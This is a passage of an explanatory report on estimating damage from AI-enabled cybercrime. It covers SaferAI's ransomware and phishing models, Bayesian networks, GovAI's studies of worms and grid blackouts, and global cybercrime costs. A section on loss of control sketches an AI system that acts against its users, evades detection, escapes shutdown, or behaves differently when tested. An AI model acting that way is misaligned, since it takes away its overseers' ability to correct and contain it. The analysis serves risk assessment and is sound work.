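| OC3 | about ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million | flooding a service with traffic; ransomware against small firms; ransomware against large firms |
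| OC4 | a leading hacking institution | sabotage of a small utility; sabotage of a large utility |
| OC5 | the top unit of a leading state | espionage against a weapons maker |

The ransomware and sabotage scenarios come in pairs to test whether AI helps the same attackers take on larger, better-defended victims.

### Estimating the damage without AI

The first calculation assumes that AI gives attackers negligible help. In the small-firm ransomware scenario, a gang breaks into a company's network, copies its data, locks its files and demands a ransom.

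Nobody keeps a register of such gangs, so Murray and colleagues estimated their number, starting from about 700 groups and individuals who use ransomware supplied by larger criminal operators. They assumed that 200 of these were gangs of about ten people, that 40% of the gangs attacked firms of the right size, that 40% of those both stole and locked data, and that 29% of those broke in by the route in the scenario. That leaves about ten gangs, with a plausible range of one to 40.

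The expected damage depends heavily on the second 40%. Other reports found data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases, although some of those thieves may not have locked any files. Using 90% instead of 40% would raise the number of gangs to about 21 and double the expected damage.

Three methods gave different estimates of how many attacks each gang attempts per year: 150 based on the hours of work involved, 350 based on past successes, and 400 based on the income a gang would need to stay motivated. The final estimate was 200, with a range of 75 to 500.

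To find the chance of success, they divided the attack into stages, using a catalogue of attackers' tactics from MITRE. The attack fails if any stage fails. The starting estimates were 60% for getting in, 50% for running malicious software, 70% for gaining an administrator's powers, 65% for spreading through the network and 80% for locking the files:

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.65 × 0.8 ≈ 11%

The other stages rarely fail, and the overall chance of success is about 10%. Ten gangs each making 200 attempts a year would succeed about 200 times. If each success cost $500,000, a made-up figure, the expected damage would be $100 million a year.

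### Adding AI to the estimate

SaferAI links these quantities to AI through two benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. Cybench is a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Experts read a task and estimate each quantity, assuming that attackers have an AI system able to solve that task and every easier one. For example, an expert might judge that a system able to solve a certain task would raise the number of gangs from 10 to 15.

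Getting these estimates from experts takes a lot of work. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They covered only one scenario, ransomware against small firms, but each expert still had to give 50 best guesses, each with a range and a confidence level. The experts then discussed and revised their answers. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented specialists, such as a malware analyst. One human expert checked the output for implausible values.

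A computer combines the experts' answers using Monte Carlo simulation (repeated random sampling), much as FAIR analysts do for a single company. In each round, it picks an expert at random, draws a value from that expert's range for each quantity, and multiplies the values.

Multiplying the best guesses would be simpler, but it gives too low an answer when a range stretches much further up than down. For quantities such as the number of gangs, SaferAI calculates the average as

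average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If one and 40 are firm limits, the average number of gangs is 13.5. The average number of attempts per gang, calculated the same way, is 229. Multiplying these averages gives about 3,100 attempts a year, compared with 2,000 from the best guesses.

### What the nine models showed

Murray and colleagues compared the expected damage without AI to the expected damage at two levels of AI ability: the best benchmark scores they had in October 2025, and a hypothetical system that could solve all the tasks. At the October 2025 level, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest rise for phishing by amateurs. The simulated experts' reasons were that AI could already write personalised emails and gather information about the recipients. Estimates rose again at the higher level.

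Seven out of nine is a poor estimate of how often AI helps attackers, because the researchers left out scenarios in which they expected it to help very little.

Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms. One reason the simulated experts gave was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall isn't evidence about whether AI helps attackers, because it came from the experts' ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetric than those in the estimate without AI. Suppose the range without AI is one to 40 gangs, with ten most likely, and the range with AI is eight to 14, with 11 most likely. The best guess has gone up by 10%, but the average has dropped from 13.5 to 11.

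Murray and colleagues used logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, to work out how much each factor contributed to the changes. If AI doubled the number of attackers and quadrupled their chance of success, damage would rise eightfold. An eightfold rise is three doublings, one from the number of attackers and two from their chance of success, so the first factor would get one-third of the credit and the second two-thirds.

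The quantity that ranked first varied by scenario, but it was never attempts per attacker. The simulated experts expected more attacks to attract more police attention. The results showed no consistent pattern across RAND's classes, so they don't support the common view that AI mainly helps amateurs. They also didn't clearly show that AI would lead ransomware gangs to target larger firms.

### Human and simulated experts

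Human and simulated experts can be compared only on ransomware against small firms. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and always within 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower than the human ones.

Gaps like that compound when the quantities are multiplied together. If two quantities are each 70% too low, their product is 9% of what it should be, about an elevenfold difference. The human experts expected a much larger increase in total damage from AI than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

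Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think they can help show which risks deserve priority. Even this use is doubtful for the eight scenarios estimated by only simulated experts. If simulated experts underestimate quantities more than probabilities, a scenario in which AI mainly adds attackers will rank too low relative to one in which AI mainly makes each attack more likely to succeed.

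The human answers also have problems. A few very high estimates pulled the average above the middle half of the simulated results, and one expert apparently ignored the starting value and gave a figure only a third as large.

Still, the discussion showed that experts disagreed about what keeps new gangs out of ransomware, which a single probability of catastrophe would have hidden. Some thought it was a shortage of technical skill, in which case AI could add many more gangs. Others thought the main barrier was earning established criminals' trust. One ransomware operator had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin, and AI doesn't reduce that cost. Researchers could test these views by tracking whether the number of gangs grows as models improve.

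### Bayesian networks

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps is awkward when one fact affects several of them. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, recommend Bayesian networks for such cases. They had found that AI companies' thresholds for dangerous cyber abilities generally lacked probabilities. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is something uncertain and each arrow shows that one node affects the probability of another. SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, with the benchmark scores as their starting nodes.

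Phishing makes a good small example. The four nodes are whether AI wrote an email, whether the email is convincing, whether it gets past the company's filter and whether an employee clicks on its link. These probabilities are invented:

- AI writes half of the emails.
- 80% of the AI-written emails are convincing, compared with 20% of the others.
- The filter lets through 50% of convincing emails and 10% of unconvincing ones.
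- Employees click on 40% of the convincing emails that reach them and 10% of the unconvincing ones.

| Out of 10,000 emails | Sent | Past the filter | Clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written, convincing | 4,000 | 2,000 | 800 |
| AI-written, unconvincing | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Human-written, convincing | 1,000 | 500 | 200 |
| Human-written, unconvincing | 4,000 | 400 | 40 |
| Total | 10,000 | 3,000 | 1,050 |

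An email therefore has a 10.5% chance of getting a click. Treating the steps as independent would give 7.5%, which is the 30% of emails that pass the filter multiplied by 25%, the average of the two click rates. That is too low because most of the emails that reach employees are convincing.

An analyst can also use the network to reason from effects back to causes. A given email has a 50% chance of having been written by AI, but once an employee has clicked, that chance rises to 77% (810 out of 1,050). The same reasoning can help identify the most likely causes of a rise in successful attacks.

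Changing one number at a time shows where a defence would help most. If a better filter let through only 10% of convincing emails, clicks would fall from 1,050 to 250. AI-written emails would then get clicks 3.4% of the time, less than the 4.8% that human-written emails got with the old filter.

Experiments can supply some of these numbers. Jackson and colleagues cite one in which people clicked on 54% of fully automated AI phishing emails. The rate was about the same for emails from human experts and 12% for ordinary phishing emails. In the same study, an AI model detected 97% of phishing emails with no false alarms. But there is still no standard way to turn most test results into the probabilities used in a network. Security companies' reports can help fill the gaps, but someone has to keep revising the network as attackers change their methods.

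### What nuclear and aviation safety can lend

Both teams borrow from probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use for nuclear plants and aircraft. The engineers work backwards from an accident to its possible causes, or forwards from a fault to its possible consequences, and then give each step a probability.

American aviation rules require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, as Murray and colleagues note in their paper on the method. That is about 114,000 years of continuous flying, far too long to test on a single plane. Engineers can instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts, which they can get from tests and service records even when no plane has ever been lost in that way. If a plane is lost only when two separate systems fail in the same hour, and each has a one-in-100,000 chance of failing,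 the chance of losing the plane is one in 10 billion per hour.

This works only if the systems fail independently. If a fault in a shared power supply disables both once in a million hours, the plane is a thousand times less safe than the standard requires.

AI has few such records. Murray and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues that estimates the probability of harm as

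P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if someone misuses it)

Multiplying invented probabilities of 50%, 10% and 1% gives 0.05%. If each of the last two could be three times higher or lower, the result could range from 0.006% to 0.45%. Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands of probability, which reflect this uncertainty better than a precise figure but could be too wide to show whether a threat belongs near the top or the bottom of a ranking.

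Murray and colleagues point out that the absence of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on how likely they are. But that limit applies only while conditions stay the same, and AI may change them.

The method can still expose mistakes without a long history. If a model predicts that AI will increase phishing damage tenfold and recorded losses barely change, its makers will need to explain the difference.

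### Where the models break

The October 2025 results predate powerful models such as Anthropic's Mythos, and SaferAI had no BountyBench results for the systems that were newest at the time. The hypothetical system that solves every benchmark task may be a closer guide to current models, but the benchmarks can't distinguish a system with full marks from a much stronger one.

Converting benchmark scores into model inputs also loses detail. Murray and colleagues ranked 47 BountyBench tasks from easiest to hardest, and the best system in their data had solved those ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. They treated it as having solved the 14 easiest tasks, though it had solved only two of them. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, yet phishing, which depends on deception, showed the largest increase.

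Success at one stage of an attack is also correlated with success at the others. SaferAI asks experts for the chance that each stage succeeds given that the previous one did, which is correct in principle but hard to work out mentally. Suppose an attack has five stages, and half of all gangs succeed at each stage 90% of the time while the other half succeed 30% of the time. The average for a single stage is 60%, and five stages at 60% give an 8% chance of overall success. The true figure is 30%, because the gangs that pass the first stage are mostly the skilled ones. To arrive at that figure, an expert would have to estimate the five stages at 60%, 75%, 84%, 88% and 89%.

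Nine scenarios are too few to add up to the total damage from AI-enabled cybercrime, and none of them covers a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. The estimates can also miss the rarest outcomes within a scenario. Suppose one successful ransomware attack in 10,000 caused $10 billion of damage, as the NotPetya worm did. At 200 successes a year, that would happen about once in 50 years, but it would add $1 million to the average damage per successful attack and raise the expected annual damage in the earlier example from $100 million to $300 million. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts find such events hard to judge and suggest modelling them separately, as Halstead and Righetti do for worms.

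The omissions so far mostly make the estimates too low, but others make them too high. SaferAI's models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to AI, on the grounds that determined people can get round most safeguards. If only half of the attackers could, the increase in damage would shrink by about half. The models also leave out new defences, because the researchers expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be true for a year or two, but the phishing example shows that a better filter can more than offset the effect of AI on the emails. A forecast several years ahead that leaves out defenders is therefore closer to a worst case than to an expected value.

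### From phishing to loss of control

Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover all four of the European Commission's main risks, including loss of control over an AI system. They don't claim it suits slower, more diffuse harms such as job losses.

Some of this method carries over easily to loss-of-control scenarios, which also have stages. A system would have to act against its users' wishes, avoid detection, get beyond the reach of the people who could shut it down, and then do serious damage. Writing down the stages forces people to say what would have to happen, and a stage that looks especially difficult is a good place to add a safeguard. Jackson and colleagues make this argument for Bayesian networks, which can represent an event that has never happened.

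The numbers are much harder to apply to loss of control. SaferAI measures the effect of AI as the ratio of damage with AI to damage without it, but loss of control over AI can't happen without AI, so the ratio would require dividing by zero. The benchmarks also fit poorly because they measure whether a system can do something. That is most of what matters when a criminal uses the system as a tool, since the criminal supplies the intention. When the system itself is the actor, researchers also need to estimate how likely it is to try, and a system that can tell it is being tested may behave differently in real use.

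Attempts by AI systems are also less independent of one another. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of an AI system, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of acting against its users in a given year. If the copies fail independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one will do so, probably alone. If they all share the same hidden flaw, there may be a one-in-10,000 chance that every copy does so at once. The expected number of failures is one in both cases, but the company could probably contain a single rogue copy, while 10,000 might overwhelm it. An equation that multiplies attackers by attempts by average damage gives the same result for both cases.

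Using the same method for phishing and loss of control of an AI system is more useful for describing the two threats than for ranking them. Analysts can check a phishing estimate against the next year's losses and correct it, but an estimate for loss of control would rest almost entirely on judgement. Expressing both in dollars per year would make them look equally well founded.

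## Two large attacks worked out: computer worms and a power-grid blackout

Most phishing and ransomware attacks do limited damage to one victim at a time. In July 2026 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published two reports on much larger attacks: the study of computer worms by Halstead and Righetti, and *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* by Matthew van der Merwe. Both consider damage of around $100 billion, but they reach very different conclusions about how much AI would help the attackers.

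### What worms have cost, and what they could have cost

The usual figures for the two worst worms, $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya, are rough. For NotPetya, Halstead and Righetti rely mainly on a study by Crosignani and colleagues, who found $1.8 billion in losses at eight infected companies and a $7.3 billion fall in revenue further down their supply chains. That total may be too high because competitors probably picked up some of the lost sales, or too low because it leaves out Ukrainian companies, though three-quarters of the infections were in Ukraine. An estimate that starts from a Ukrainian minister's claim about the country's losses is only $2.6 billion. For WannaCry, Halstead and Righetti consider anything from $1 billion to $4 billion credible.

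The figures for older worms are less reliable. A dataset by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer includes a claim that SoBig, a 2003 worm, cost $65 billion. At a congressional hearing that year, estimates for the same worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. Johansmeyer distrusts these numbers, and Halstead and Righetti use his data mainly to see how often large worms appear and who releases them.

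They argue that both of the 2017 worms could have done about $100 billion of damage with modest changes. WannaCry contained an off switch, which a researcher triggered after about seven hours. By then it had infected 230,000 computers, and the number was doubling roughly every 1.2 hours. If nobody had installed the available security update, the worm would have reached all of the roughly 400 million vulnerable computers in another 13 hours at that rate. If the damage had grown in proportion, it would have been almost $4 trillion.

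Halstead and Righetti don't believe that figure. A worm slows down as it runs out of new victims, and defenders have time to disconnect their systems. A company that has already shut down also loses little more when the rest of its computers fail.

Their other estimates are lower:

- NotPetya's makers aimed it at Ukraine, where the minister put the loss at 0.5% of GDP. The same share of the world economy would be $408 billion.
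- Replacing 5% of the world's computers would cost $25 billion, according to the report, although its inputs of 100 million computers at $500 each multiply to $50 billion.
- The insurer Lloyd's modelled a similar worm and arrived at $85 billion to $193 billion.

Halstead and Righetti estimate that a worst-case worm in 2017 would have caused about $100 billion in losses. Security has improved since then, so they treat $150 billion as a rough upper limit for a worm today and $10 billion as a rough lower limit. These figures cover only economic losses and exclude any deaths that might result if a worm disrupted hospitals, as WannaCry did in England.

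### Who would release a worm, and who could

Halstead and Righetti split the risk into three parts: whether attackers can release a destructive worm, whether they are willing to, and how much damage it would do.

People willing to release large worms used to be common. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers released one after another, some to make money and others to cause disruption or show off. Better email filters and automatic updates then made such attacks too difficult for them. Johansmeyer's data contain only two large worms since 2009, WannaCry from North Korea and NotPetya from Russia. Both used tools that the US National Security Agency had developed and that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in April 2017. Both worms appeared within about two months of the leak.

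The leaked tools included what Halstead and Righetti call "elite exploits". An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. An elite exploit needs no action by the victim, gives the attacker a high level of control, and works against more than 10 million systems. Halstead and Righetti argue that building one is much harder than everything else involved in making a worm. The ability to build one is therefore a capability bottleneck, meaning that attackers lack it and many of them would go ahead if they had it.

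The price of elite exploits is evidence that very few lone hackers can build them. Brokers, whose customers include governments, pay millions of dollars for one. If even a small share of the world's lone hackers could build them, the supply would be large and the price would collapse.

The table gives the two authors' own median estimates for one year with no further progress in AI. The numbers of actors come from their survey.

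| Attackers | How many | At least one is willing | Able to build an elite exploit | Able to do the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | about 1 million | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Lone professionals | 10,000 to 100,000 | 85% | 0.1% | 8% |
| Criminal groups and similar teams | 100 to 1,000 | 4% | 6% | 33% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 10 to 50 | 4% | 33% | 100% |
| The most capable states | about 5 | 3% | 95% | 100% |

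Few attackers are both willing and able to release a worm. States have good reason to hold back because worms are hard to control; NotPetya, for example, damaged companies in Russia too. Worms are also a poor way to make money. WannaCry brought in about $250,000, while North Korea stole $81 million in a single targeted attack on Bangladesh's central bank. Criminal groups also worry that a worm would attract too much police attention.

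For each class of attacker, multiplying the three percentages gives *p*, the chance that it releases a worm that year. The chance of at least one attack is then

P(attack) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅)

With the figures in the table, this comes to about 4% a year, nearly all of it from states. Two such worms appeared between 2009 and 2025, which is a higher rate of about 13% a year. But both depended on the same leak, so they are weak evidence that such attacks happen that often.

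If AI let a quarter of lone professionals build elite exploits and changed nothing else, their chance of releasing a worm would rise from almost nothing to 1.7% (25% × 8% × 85%), and the overall chance would rise from about 4% to about 6%. If AI also raised their chance of completing the remaining work from 8% to 50%, the overall chance would be about 14%. The remaining work therefore matters a good deal once the main bottleneck is gone. The 2017 leak is further evidence of this, because no lone hacker or criminal group managed to turn the leaked tools into a major worm before most victims had updated their systems. Halstead and Righetti think an AI system that could build the exploit would probably help with the other tasks as well, since both depend on coding skill.

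The model also treats everyone in a class as equally able, which probably understates the risk from large classes. An 85% chance that at least one lone professional is willing corresponds to about two willing hackers on average. If each of them separately had a 2% chance of being able, the chance of an attack would be nearly 4%, rather than 1.7%. Halstead and Righetti write that, in retrospect, it might have been better to include the number of actors separately.

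### What the survey respondents expected

Halstead and Righetti also ran a small survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. In the summer of 2025, 13 superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts answered, and 13 superforecasters and four experts answered a second round that winter. Respondents had to imagine a study showing that AI enabled 25% of moderately skilled hackers, working alone and full-time for three months, to build elite exploits. By default, they were to assume that anyone could download the AI model and that it had no safeguards.

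When Halstead and Righetti put the answers into their model, this ability raised the expected damage from the first major worm by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. They also asked directly for an estimate of the overall risk.

| Median estimate for 2026 | Experts, without the ability | Experts, with it | Superforecasters, without it | Superforecasters, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm that costs at least $10 billion | about 12% | 41% | about 5% | 15% |
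| Expected damage from all such worms | $15 billion | $67 billion | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The chance of a $10 billion worm roughly tripled in both groups. The dollar figures are less believable. Halstead and Righetti consider even the estimates without the new ability implausible, because they are about ten times what past worms would suggest. A few very small probabilities may explain much of the excess. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance that worms would do between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in the year. If the damage in that case were $5 trillion, that answer alone would add $5 billion to the expected damage, half of the superforecasters' total. Few people can tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance, but an answer of 0.01% would lower the expected damage for the year by $4.5 billion.

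The respondents disagreed most about motives. The median superforecaster gave a 90% chance that at least one criminal group or similar team would be willing to release a destructive worm. The median expert gave 60%, and Halstead and Righetti gave 4%. They point out that no such group is known to have released a worm meant to cause widespread destruction, even when worms were easier to make. Those who give higher estimates could argue that this category also includes terrorist organisations, which may not be deterred by the police.

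The survey is too small to be conclusive, because with only four experts, one changed answer can move the median a lot. Halstead and Righetti recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report, and the respondents never discussed their answers with each other. The tripling is still useful evidence, because any general tendency to exaggerate would affect both estimates and partly cancel out in the ratio.

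### How soon the bottleneck could go

According to the report's summary, the median superforecaster expected AI to reach this level in 2029 and the median expert in 2031. A later chapter gives 2030 and 2032, but both sets of dates soon looked too late.

When the respondents answered, AI models were already good at finding flaws but poor at building exploits for them. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts. The company's Mythos model succeeded 181 times on the same flaws.

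Halstead and Righetti don't think their bar has been met. None of the exploits Anthropic described had every feature of an elite exploit. They also came from expert teams with very large computing budgets, whereas the bar concerns moderately skilled hackers. Anthropic also limited access, first giving Mythos to about 150 vetted organisations and later releasing a public version, Fable, with strong safeguards against such use. But Halstead and Righetti find it hard to rule out that a model as capable as Mythos would meet the bar if anyone could download it without safeguards.

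The risk therefore depends heavily on how companies release their models. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought that two policies would reduce the risk of a $10 billion worm compared with unrestricted release, though respondents disagreed widely about how much.

One policy is to keep the model on the company's own servers and train it to refuse dangerous requests. Respondents expected this to work mainly against less skilled attackers, because more capable ones could bypass the safeguards or steal the model weights. Some feared that thieves would then sell exploits as a service. But less skilled attackers gain the most when the bottleneck is removed, so a safeguard that stops only them could still prevent much of the added risk.

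The other policy gives defenders a head start. Four large software companies and three groups of vetted security researchers would use the unrestricted model for four months, after which anyone could download it. Several respondents doubted that four months would be enough, and the report's time estimates support their doubt. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that users of common software install 90% of security updates within two weeks to three months. Most users would therefore be safe from a flaw fixed in the first month, but many could still be exposed to one fixed in the fourth. The larger benefit, new software that its makers have checked with AI before release, would probably take six to 12 months to arrive. Some respondents also objected that the open release would undo much of the benefit.

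S&P Global reported that a US executive order in June 2026 set up a channel through which operators of critical infrastructure can work with the government and frontier AI companies to fix flaws before anyone exploits them. The order also told federal agencies to help organisations such as local electricity utilities get AI-enabled security tools.

### What a $100 billion blackout would take

According to GovAI, a cyberattack on the US grid would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week to do $100 billion of damage. That is about $143 per person per day, a little over half of daily US economic output per person. A blackout that affected one city or lasted one evening would cost far less.

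Such an attack would be about 10,000 times more disruptive than any recorded cyberattack on a grid. If disruption means the number of people multiplied by the days they spend without power, the scenario comes to 700 million person-days. One ten-thousandth of that is 70,000 person-days, the equivalent of 280,000 people losing power for six hours. By comparison, a $100 billion worm would be only about ten times as costly as NotPetya.

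Recent attacks have still been far smaller than GovAI's scenario. An article from Georgia Tech attributes a blackout in Caracas on 3 January 2026, during the US operation to seize Nicolás Maduro, to a cyberattack. Even if a million people had lost power for a full day, GovAI's scenario would be 700 times larger. Washington Free Beacon's *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy*, an opinion piece, says that Iranian hackers shut down a British power plant for several days in 2026, but that the plant was minor and the attack did little damage. In *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*, McDonnell (2026) reports that a senior US energy official said the grid's expansion to meet demand from AI was giving attackers more targets, but notes that the country had so far avoided a large-scale breach of its grid.

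Insurance Journal describes an even higher estimate, from a Lloyd's and University of Cambridge scenario in which 93 million Americans lose power and losses reach as much as $1 trillion. At $143 per person per day, losses would take about 75 days to reach that total, so the scenario must assume a much longer blackout, a much higher daily cost, or some of both. In *Lights Out*, Johansmeyer (2025) compares such attacks with hurricanes and is sceptical of the threat, writing that the fear is real "even if the risk may not be".

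### Why no single skill is missing

GovAI examined two ways to cause a blackout on this scale: damaging critical equipment, and setting off a chain of failures and then keeping the power off. Neither had a single narrow bottleneck. Attackers mostly lack the capacity to coordinate many different skills against dozens or even hundreds of targets.

Individual targets may still be vulnerable. The Council on Foreign Relations judged that security measures were unlikely to stop a determined and capable attacker. But cutting power to 100 million people and keeping it off while engineers work to restore it is much harder than getting into one utility.

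A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this matters for AI. Suppose each attack requires five abilities, and the attacker's chance of success is the product of the five.

| | Worm | Blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Chances for the five abilities | 0.1%, and 90% for each of the others | 20% each |
| Chance of success | 0.07% | 0.03% |
| Change due to AI | the 0.1% rises to 25% | one 20% rises to 100% |
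| New chance of success | 16% | 0.16% |
| Increase | 250 times | 5 times |

Both attacks start with almost the same low chance of success. Improving one ability makes the worm a serious threat, but the blackout remains very unlikely even if AI perfects one of the abilities it requires. For the blackout to have a 16% chance of success, AI would have to raise all five abilities to about 70%.

The grid is therefore fairly safe from narrow progress in AI, but not necessarily from broad progress. If teams of AI agents could supply the missing coordination, all five abilities might improve together. GovAI argues that AI capable of enabling less skilled attackers to cause a $100 billion blackout would probably pose more serious risks in other areas. That is a good reason not to rank the grid first.

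The most capable states may already be able to carry out such an attack, so it is unclear how much AI would add to the risk from them. Outside open conflict, the prospect of retaliation or escalation restrains them. The grid scenario that Murray and colleagues modelled assumes this restraint. In it, a state wants to be able to cut off about a million customers and cause billions of dollars in losses without doing so much damage that the United States would clearly retaliate. This restraint can disappear once fighting starts, as it did in Caracas.

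### Why $10 billion may be a better threshold

AI developers need to decide which abilities should trigger extra safeguards. GovAI concludes that the $100 billion blackout is a poor trigger for costly measures aimed at that one scenario. By the time a model could help less skilled attackers cause such a blackout, it would probably have passed more serious danger points already. If the model helped only the most capable states, its developer would have trouble telling whether the risk had changed.

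GovAI considers a $10 billion grid attack qualitatively easier to carry out than the larger attack, and so possibly a more useful basis for a threshold. A threshold at that level should give warning earlier, while safeguards can still make a difference. The smaller attack also has the same expected loss as the larger one if it is ten times as likely.

Although a grid attack is easier, causing $10 billion in damage would still require 10 million people to lose power for a week, assuming damage rises in proportion to person-days without power. That is about 1,000 times the disruption of the largest recorded grid attack, whereas a worm has already caused $10 billion in damage.

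A worm threshold is also easier to test than a grid threshold. Halstead and Righetti recommend that AI companies check whether their models can build elite exploits, and clear evidence that a model can would be a strong warning. For the grid, a company would have to test many abilities and then judge whether an attacker could combine them. Neither report specifies how much risk is acceptable. A developer would also have to weigh these attacks against everyday cybercrime, which GovAI covers separately in *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*.

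## When many small losses add up to more than one disaster

Almost anyone would call a worm or a blackout that cost $100 billion a disaster. Ordinary cybercrime probably costs several times as much every year, through millions of frauds, thefts and break-ins that rarely make the news. If AI made these crimes a little more common or more profitable, the extra losses could match those from such a disaster.

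*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a GovAI report, estimates that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate is meant as a baseline, because nobody can say how much damage a 20% rise in cybercrime would do without knowing how much it costs already.

### What cybercrime costs now

Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 estimates of the global cost, which ranged from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. The security company eSentire put the cost for 2024 at $9.5 trillion, or more than $1,100 for every person on Earth, but did not publish a method. Companies that sell security also have a reason to publicise large numbers.

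Some of the other huge figures measure something other than yearly losses. In 2018, researchers at RAND built three models that gave totals of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. The first two leave out the probability of an attack, so they estimate potential damage rather than actual damage. The second includes cornfields among the assets exposed to hackers. For the third, the researchers assumed that every company in an industry loses the same share of its revenue as the victims in a database of about 900 unusually costly incidents. The result is about 22% of world economic output, which isn't believable as a yearly loss, and the researchers weren't trying to measure one.

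GovAI's estimate has three parts.

| Cost | Main evidence | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Theft, ransom and repairs at businesses and public bodies | UK government survey of 2,180 businesses | $200 billion |
| Money lost by individuals | academic survey of about 10,000 US adults | $200 billion |
| Other spending on defence | market research on cybersecurity sales | $100 billion |

It leaves out stolen trade secrets, damaged reputations, lost trust in online services and harm to national security.

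The business figure depends heavily on a guess about how much companies lose in incidents other than their worst. The British survey asked each company only about its worst incident of the year, which cost $726 on average, including companies that lost nothing. Companies that suffered any attacks had about 20 a year. Lukosiute and colleagues tripled the cost of the worst incident to cover the rest, then scaled the result up to the public sector and the world. The global figure would be about $60 billion if only the worst incident had cost anything, and about $1.2 trillion if all 20 had cost as much as the worst. They reasonably think the truth is nearer the low end, since the worst incident probably accounts for much of a company's losses.

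### An inconsistency in the figure for individuals

The American survey, from 2020, asked about six crimes, including bank and card fraud, extortion and goods that never arrived. The average loss was $49 per adult per year. To get a global figure for all cybercrime against individuals, Lukosiute and colleagues calculate

global loss = loss per adult × inflation ÷ share of cybercrime covered × US adults × ratio of world GDP to US GDP

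Their table of inputs has 14% as the share of cybercrime that the six crimes cover, but their calculation uses 30%:

$49 × 1.25 ÷ 0.30 × 267 million × 3.8 ≈ $207 billion

The published figure is $240 billion, rounded to $200 billion in the total. Using 14% instead gives $444 billion and raises the total for all cybercrime from about $500 billion to about $740 billion.

Lukosiute and colleagues give two figures for 2024, and it isn't clear which is right. They write in one place that the share is still roughly 30% of incidents, and in another that coverage fell from 30% in 2019 to 14%. The appendix they cite for the 14% is missing from the report. If 14% is a share of the money lost rather than of crimes, it is probably the better figure, because investment scams cost far more per victim than undelivered parcels.

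The $49 figure is also uncertain, because $38 of it comes from bank and card fraud, and only about 1% of respondents, or roughly 100 people, reported losing money that way.

A total of $740 billion is well within the 90% interval, so the mistake doesn't change the order of magnitude. But it changes the total by more than twice the $100 billion that a 20% rise would add.

### What a 20% rise would add

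A 20% rise on $500 billion is $100 billion a year. Some AI developers have treated damage on roughly that scale as catastrophic, though they usually meant damage from a single event. The result varies considerably across the interval.

| Cybercrime now, per year | Added by a 20% rise | Rise needed to add $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $20 billion | 100% |
| $500 billion | $100 billion | 20% |
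| $740 billion | $148 billion | 13.5% |
| $1 trillion | $200 billion | 10% |

To add $100 billion in losses, AI would have to double cybercrime if current losses are at the low end of the range ($100 billion), but increase it by only 10% if they are at the high end ($1 trillion).

Lukosiute and colleagues think a 20% rise could plausibly come from making existing crimes more efficient, without any new kind of attack, but they don't predict one. They also think AI could help defenders enough to make cybercrime less costly overall. The sum assumes that defence spending rises along with crime. If only the losses rose, 20% would add $80 billion.

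The extra cost would recur every year, unlike the cost of a blackout. Over ten years, the extra cost would total $1 trillion, as much as ten $100 billion blackouts.

### Why nobody could see it in the data

If the true cost rose from $500 billion to $600 billion, both figures would fall well within the present interval. Repeating the same survey every year would cancel out some errors, such as the error in scaling up from the United States to the world, which might be the same proportion each time. But other errors change from year to year. If the six crimes' share of cybercrime really did fall from 30% to 14% in five years, a survey limited to those six would have missed most of the growth.

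Crime reports have a similar problem. The LEAP panel was asked to forecast losses reported to the FBI, which rose from $16.6 billion in 2024 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. AI may not have caused all of this roughly 25% increase. Criminals may have stolen more without AI's help, or victims may have reported a larger share of their losses. If victims reported 12% of their losses instead of 10%, the FBI's total would rise by 20% even if actual losses stayed the same.

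Lukosiute and colleagues suggest looking for indirect signs, such as AI-written code in malicious software, criminals discussing AI tools on their forums, and changes in whom fraud operations hire. A standing panel of experts would then judge whether damage had passed a set level. These signs would be better evidence that criminals use AI than that AI helps them steal more, because a gang that uses AI to write a program it would otherwise have written itself may do no extra damage.

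### What the same expected loss can hide

Suppose an event that would cost $10 trillion has a 1% chance of happening each year. Its expected loss is also $100 billion a year, so a ranking by expected loss would place it level with the 20% rise in cybercrime. There are still good reasons to treat the two differently.

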